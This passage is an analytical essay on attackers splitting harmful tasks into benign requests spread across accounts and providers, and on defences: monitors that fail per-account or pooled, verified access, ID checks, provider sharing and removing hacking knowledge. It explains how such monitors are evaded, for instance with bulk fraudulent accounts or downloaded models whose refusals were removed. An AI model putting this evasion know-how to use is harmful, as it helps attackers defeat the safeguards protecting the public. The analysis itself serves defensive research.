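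Sun and colleagues also worked out a balanced case with 91 tasks made up of 365 parts, in which each part had one matching legitimate request. Blocking one part of each task stops all 91 tasks, but it also blocks 91 of the 365 legitimate requests, or about 25%.

A policy that blocks a quarter of the legitimate requests matching part of some harmful task would block a much smaller share of all traffic. In one of the paper's simulated mixtures, such requests made up 0.061% of legitimate traffic, so the policy would block about 0.015% of the total, which is lower than the 0.05% refusal rate Anthropic reports. In another mixture, they made up 4.99%, and the policy would block about 1.2%. Neither mixture is an estimate of real traffic. Even if the overall rate is low, the false blocks would all fall on people whose ordinary work resembles part of an attack, and one in four of their matching requests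 would be blocked.

Stopping some tasks blocks far fewer legitimate requests than stopping others. Among the 11,393 legitimate requests Sun and colleagues used, some parts had 10 matches and others had as many as 53. Stopping every task meant blocking 17.54% of these requests, but stopping the quarter of tasks that required the least blocking meant blocking only 2.23%. A provider could therefore begin with tasks that need something few legitimate users want. In Lévi-Strauss's terms, blocking a more pre-constrained part affects fewer legitimate requests.

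### When legitimate users are recognisable

The formula assumes that an account gives no evidence of whether its user is legitimate. Defence works much better when legitimate users recur in recognisable groups and the attacker does not. If a hospital's security team has asked for the same kind of code every month for a year, the provider can keep answering the team and block the first such request from a new account. In the most favourable case, Sun and colleagues could stop every task by blocking about 0.80% of the matching legitimate requests. When every legitimate user was also new, they had to block 17.54%. This advantage disappears if the attacker can make repeated attempts.

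Their experiments also tested monitors that knew exactly what each request would supply:

| How the monitor kept its records | Attacks that succeeded | Matching legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each account | 100% | 0% |
| Together for all users | 0% | 22.3% |
| By who would combine the answers | 0% | 0% |

No provider could build the third monitor from requests alone. Of the first two, one keeps a separate record for each account, which splits the requests of an attacker who uses several accounts. The other keeps a single record for everyone, which treats unrelated users as if they were working together.

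### Invented tasks, matched requests and free accounts

The proof is sound under its assumptions, but some of them favour the attacker. Sun and colleagues used invented programming tasks and ran them only in an isolated environment. They screened 491 tasks, and the combined answers completed only 262, even with no defence in place. In the rest, some pieces didn't work or didn't fit together. The main tests used tasks already known to work, but a real attacker would not know in advance which tasks would work.

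The tests of practical monitors are much less persuasive than the proof. On tasks unlike those used to set up the monitors, every monitor that kept false blocks within the chosen limits let through at least 99% of attacks. But four of the monitors relied on a small model that read only the first 400 characters of each request. In nearly all the legitimate requests, those characters were background text that came before the request itself. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a good monitor would do.

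The proof also assumes that attack requests look just like legitimate ones. Sun and colleagues ensured this by rotating which of several matching requests counted as the attacker's. They argue that an attacker can choose any wording a legitimate user might choose. Real attackers are often less careful. The Russian-speaking operator banned by OpenAI had asked directly for malicious software. Brown and colleagues' detector could also partly identify pieces of harmful questions, even when it read them one at a time. Public data doesn't record who combined which answers, so it can't be used to measure how often attackers reveal themselves this way.

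Finally, the proof does not account for the cost of new accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, describes services that resell access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts. Other AI companies used these services to collect Claude's answers as training data for their own models. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned, according to The Hacker News (2026).

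These companies wanted to copy the model, not to assemble anything harmful, but the case shows that someone with money can get accounts in bulk. A lone fraudster might not be able to afford this, although a reseller can spread the cost over many customers. Anthropic identified the networks, so separate accounts can sometimes be linked, but it could not report on any networks it had failed to find.

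### Verified access for professionals

The limit applies only when a provider has nothing but the requests and what it can compute from them. A provider can get around it by collecting other evidence about its users, making new accounts harder to open, or controlling what people can do with the answers.

Verified access is designed to make legitimate users recognisable. Many cybersecurity defenders had been getting high refusal rates from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's Daybreak programme is meant to reduce those rates. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published by OpenAI, reports the company's own test of advanced security requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of the requests, and 2% with Daybreak Blue, the programme's lower tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised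 model available only through the higher tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95%.

If professionals can use Daybreak, OpenAI can be stricter with everyone else while wrongly blocking fewer legitimate requests. But OpenAI offers reduced refusals on its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, only through Daybreak Red, and individuals cannot apply for it, so an independent researcher with good reasons for asking still gets the standard safeguards.

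Applying is also a burden. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key, and must pass a government ID check. The programme is not available in every region, and OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification. The company also removed some individuals' access because of a technical error in its verification process, then told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. A mistake about a person's identity can block all of their specialised work, rather than the answer to a single request.

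Approval is also weak evidence of what someone will do later. A vetted professional could pass answers to somebody else. A criminal could also take over a vetted account, though the security keys make this harder.

### Identity checks and their cost to privacy

A broader approach is to check the identity of ordinary users. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks for a government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, when people try to use certain capabilities. Persona, an outside company, keeps the images, though Anthropic can view them when it needs to, such as for an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train its models on this data but may have to disclose it in response to a valid legal demand.

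Users objected when Anthropic added these checks to its privacy policy, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that privacy advocates worry about AI platforms collecting identity data from millions of people as a condition of access. Their worry is reasonable, because people discuss illnesses, debts and legal problems with chatbots, and an ID check can attach a verified name to those conversations.

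It is also unclear how much these checks would limit recombination. They make it harder to open many accounts only if the provider compares the ID documents used for different accounts, and Anthropic does not say whether it does. ID Tech Wire suggests that Anthropic will ask only some users for ID, depending on signals tied to particular capabilities. Someone collecting benign outputs may never trigger such a check, because each request looks ordinary. And if two people cooperate, each can pass with genuine documents.

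Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as one possible remedy. In principle, such a credential could let people prove that they have only one account without giving their names. That would answer part of the privacy objection, but it would not reveal that two people were sharing answers.

### Sharing between providers

Even a provider that links all its own accounts will miss parts that come from another company. The Russian operation Stop News, for example, used ChatGPT for scripts and apparently a different company's service for video. People can also reach a single model through several companies. The account networks that Anthropic found sent some of their traffic through cloud platforms that sell access to Claude.

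Providers share some information about known attackers. For example, Anthropic privately gave other companies technical indicators from the 2025 espionage campaign. Such warnings help a provider recognise an attacker someone has already caught. To detect recombination as it happens, providers would have to compare requests from people who are not yet suspects.

Providers could not tell which accounts belong to the same person just by pooling their requests. The proof already assumes the defender has a complete history, and another company's requests would only make it longer. Providers would need to share something that connects accounts, such as payment details or verified identities, but this would also let them follow a person from one service to another. If they shared bans as well, one false match could shut somebody out of several services at once.

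### Controlling how people use the answers

A provider can also try to limit what happens to an answer after it leaves the model. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling their access or extending it to outside users, and allows security testing only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. These contractual rules give OpenAI grounds to end a customer's access, but the company cannot see someone copying code into a program on another computer.

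Technical controls are stronger when the model acts for the user. OpenAI recommends running security work in isolated environments and specifying which systems the agent may touch. It also encourages customers to use "auto-review", which checks actions that need extra permissions before the agent carries them out. But customers define the scope themselves and can change the review policy, so these controls are better at preventing an agent's mistakes than at stopping a dishonest customer from harming others.

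A stricter system would require a network's owner to confirm permission before an agent could test the network. This might have stopped much of the 2025 espionage campaign, whose operators falsely claimed to be doing authorised work, even if nobody had linked their requests to each other. The requirement would inconvenience legitimate testers and would not affect text-only answers.

### Removing knowledge from the model

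A developer can instead change what the model can supply. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one still gained 48 of the 57.5 points it would have gained without the change. But it failed twice as often, 19% of the time instead of 9.5%.

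The figures come from Moonshot, and Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check them until it published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Still, Maier thought it unusual for a product launch to describe so frankly how a model's abilities were reduced.

The small drop suggests that much of a model's hacking ability does not depend on material about hacking. A model that understands operating systems and can find errors in code already has most of what it needs to hack. Removing that knowledge too would make the model worse at programming for all users.

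Removing attack material may eliminate finished attacks and some of the more specialised parts, but it leaves the ordinary parts that recombination mainly requires. The hacking test measured whether the model could do the work itself, so it doesn't show how much the removal would hinder someone combining the model's harmless answers.

### Models that run without a provider

Moonshot had good reason to make the change before release, because it planned to let anyone download the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). People who run a downloaded model on their own computers don't need an account, and the provider can't see or record their requests. They can also remove the model's refusals. The attacker in the experiments by Sun and colleagues was a downloadable model whose refusals somebody had already removed.

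For now, the size of some models makes them harder to run privately. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer, so many people will use such a model through a hosting company, which could choose to monitor them. But a well-funded group can buy its own machines, and the campaign against Sanae Takaichi already ran Chinese models on its own computers.

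Some experts think it is pointless to restrict some models when others can be downloaded. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 model to comply with a US government order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable. He found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also presented, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). If he was right, the restriction deprived legitimate users of a useful tool while attackers could use other models.

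His argument depends on the alternatives being about as good, which he claimed only for Fable. A stronger hosted model can still help an attacker who has a weaker one at home. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the same month, it acknowledged possible unforeseen risks, especially if people combined the model with other tools. Sun and colleagues also included only tasks that the downloadable model they used as the attacker could not complete alone. As downloadable models improve, there will be fewer such tasks, and people who can make every part on their own computers will have no reason to spread requests over separate accounts.
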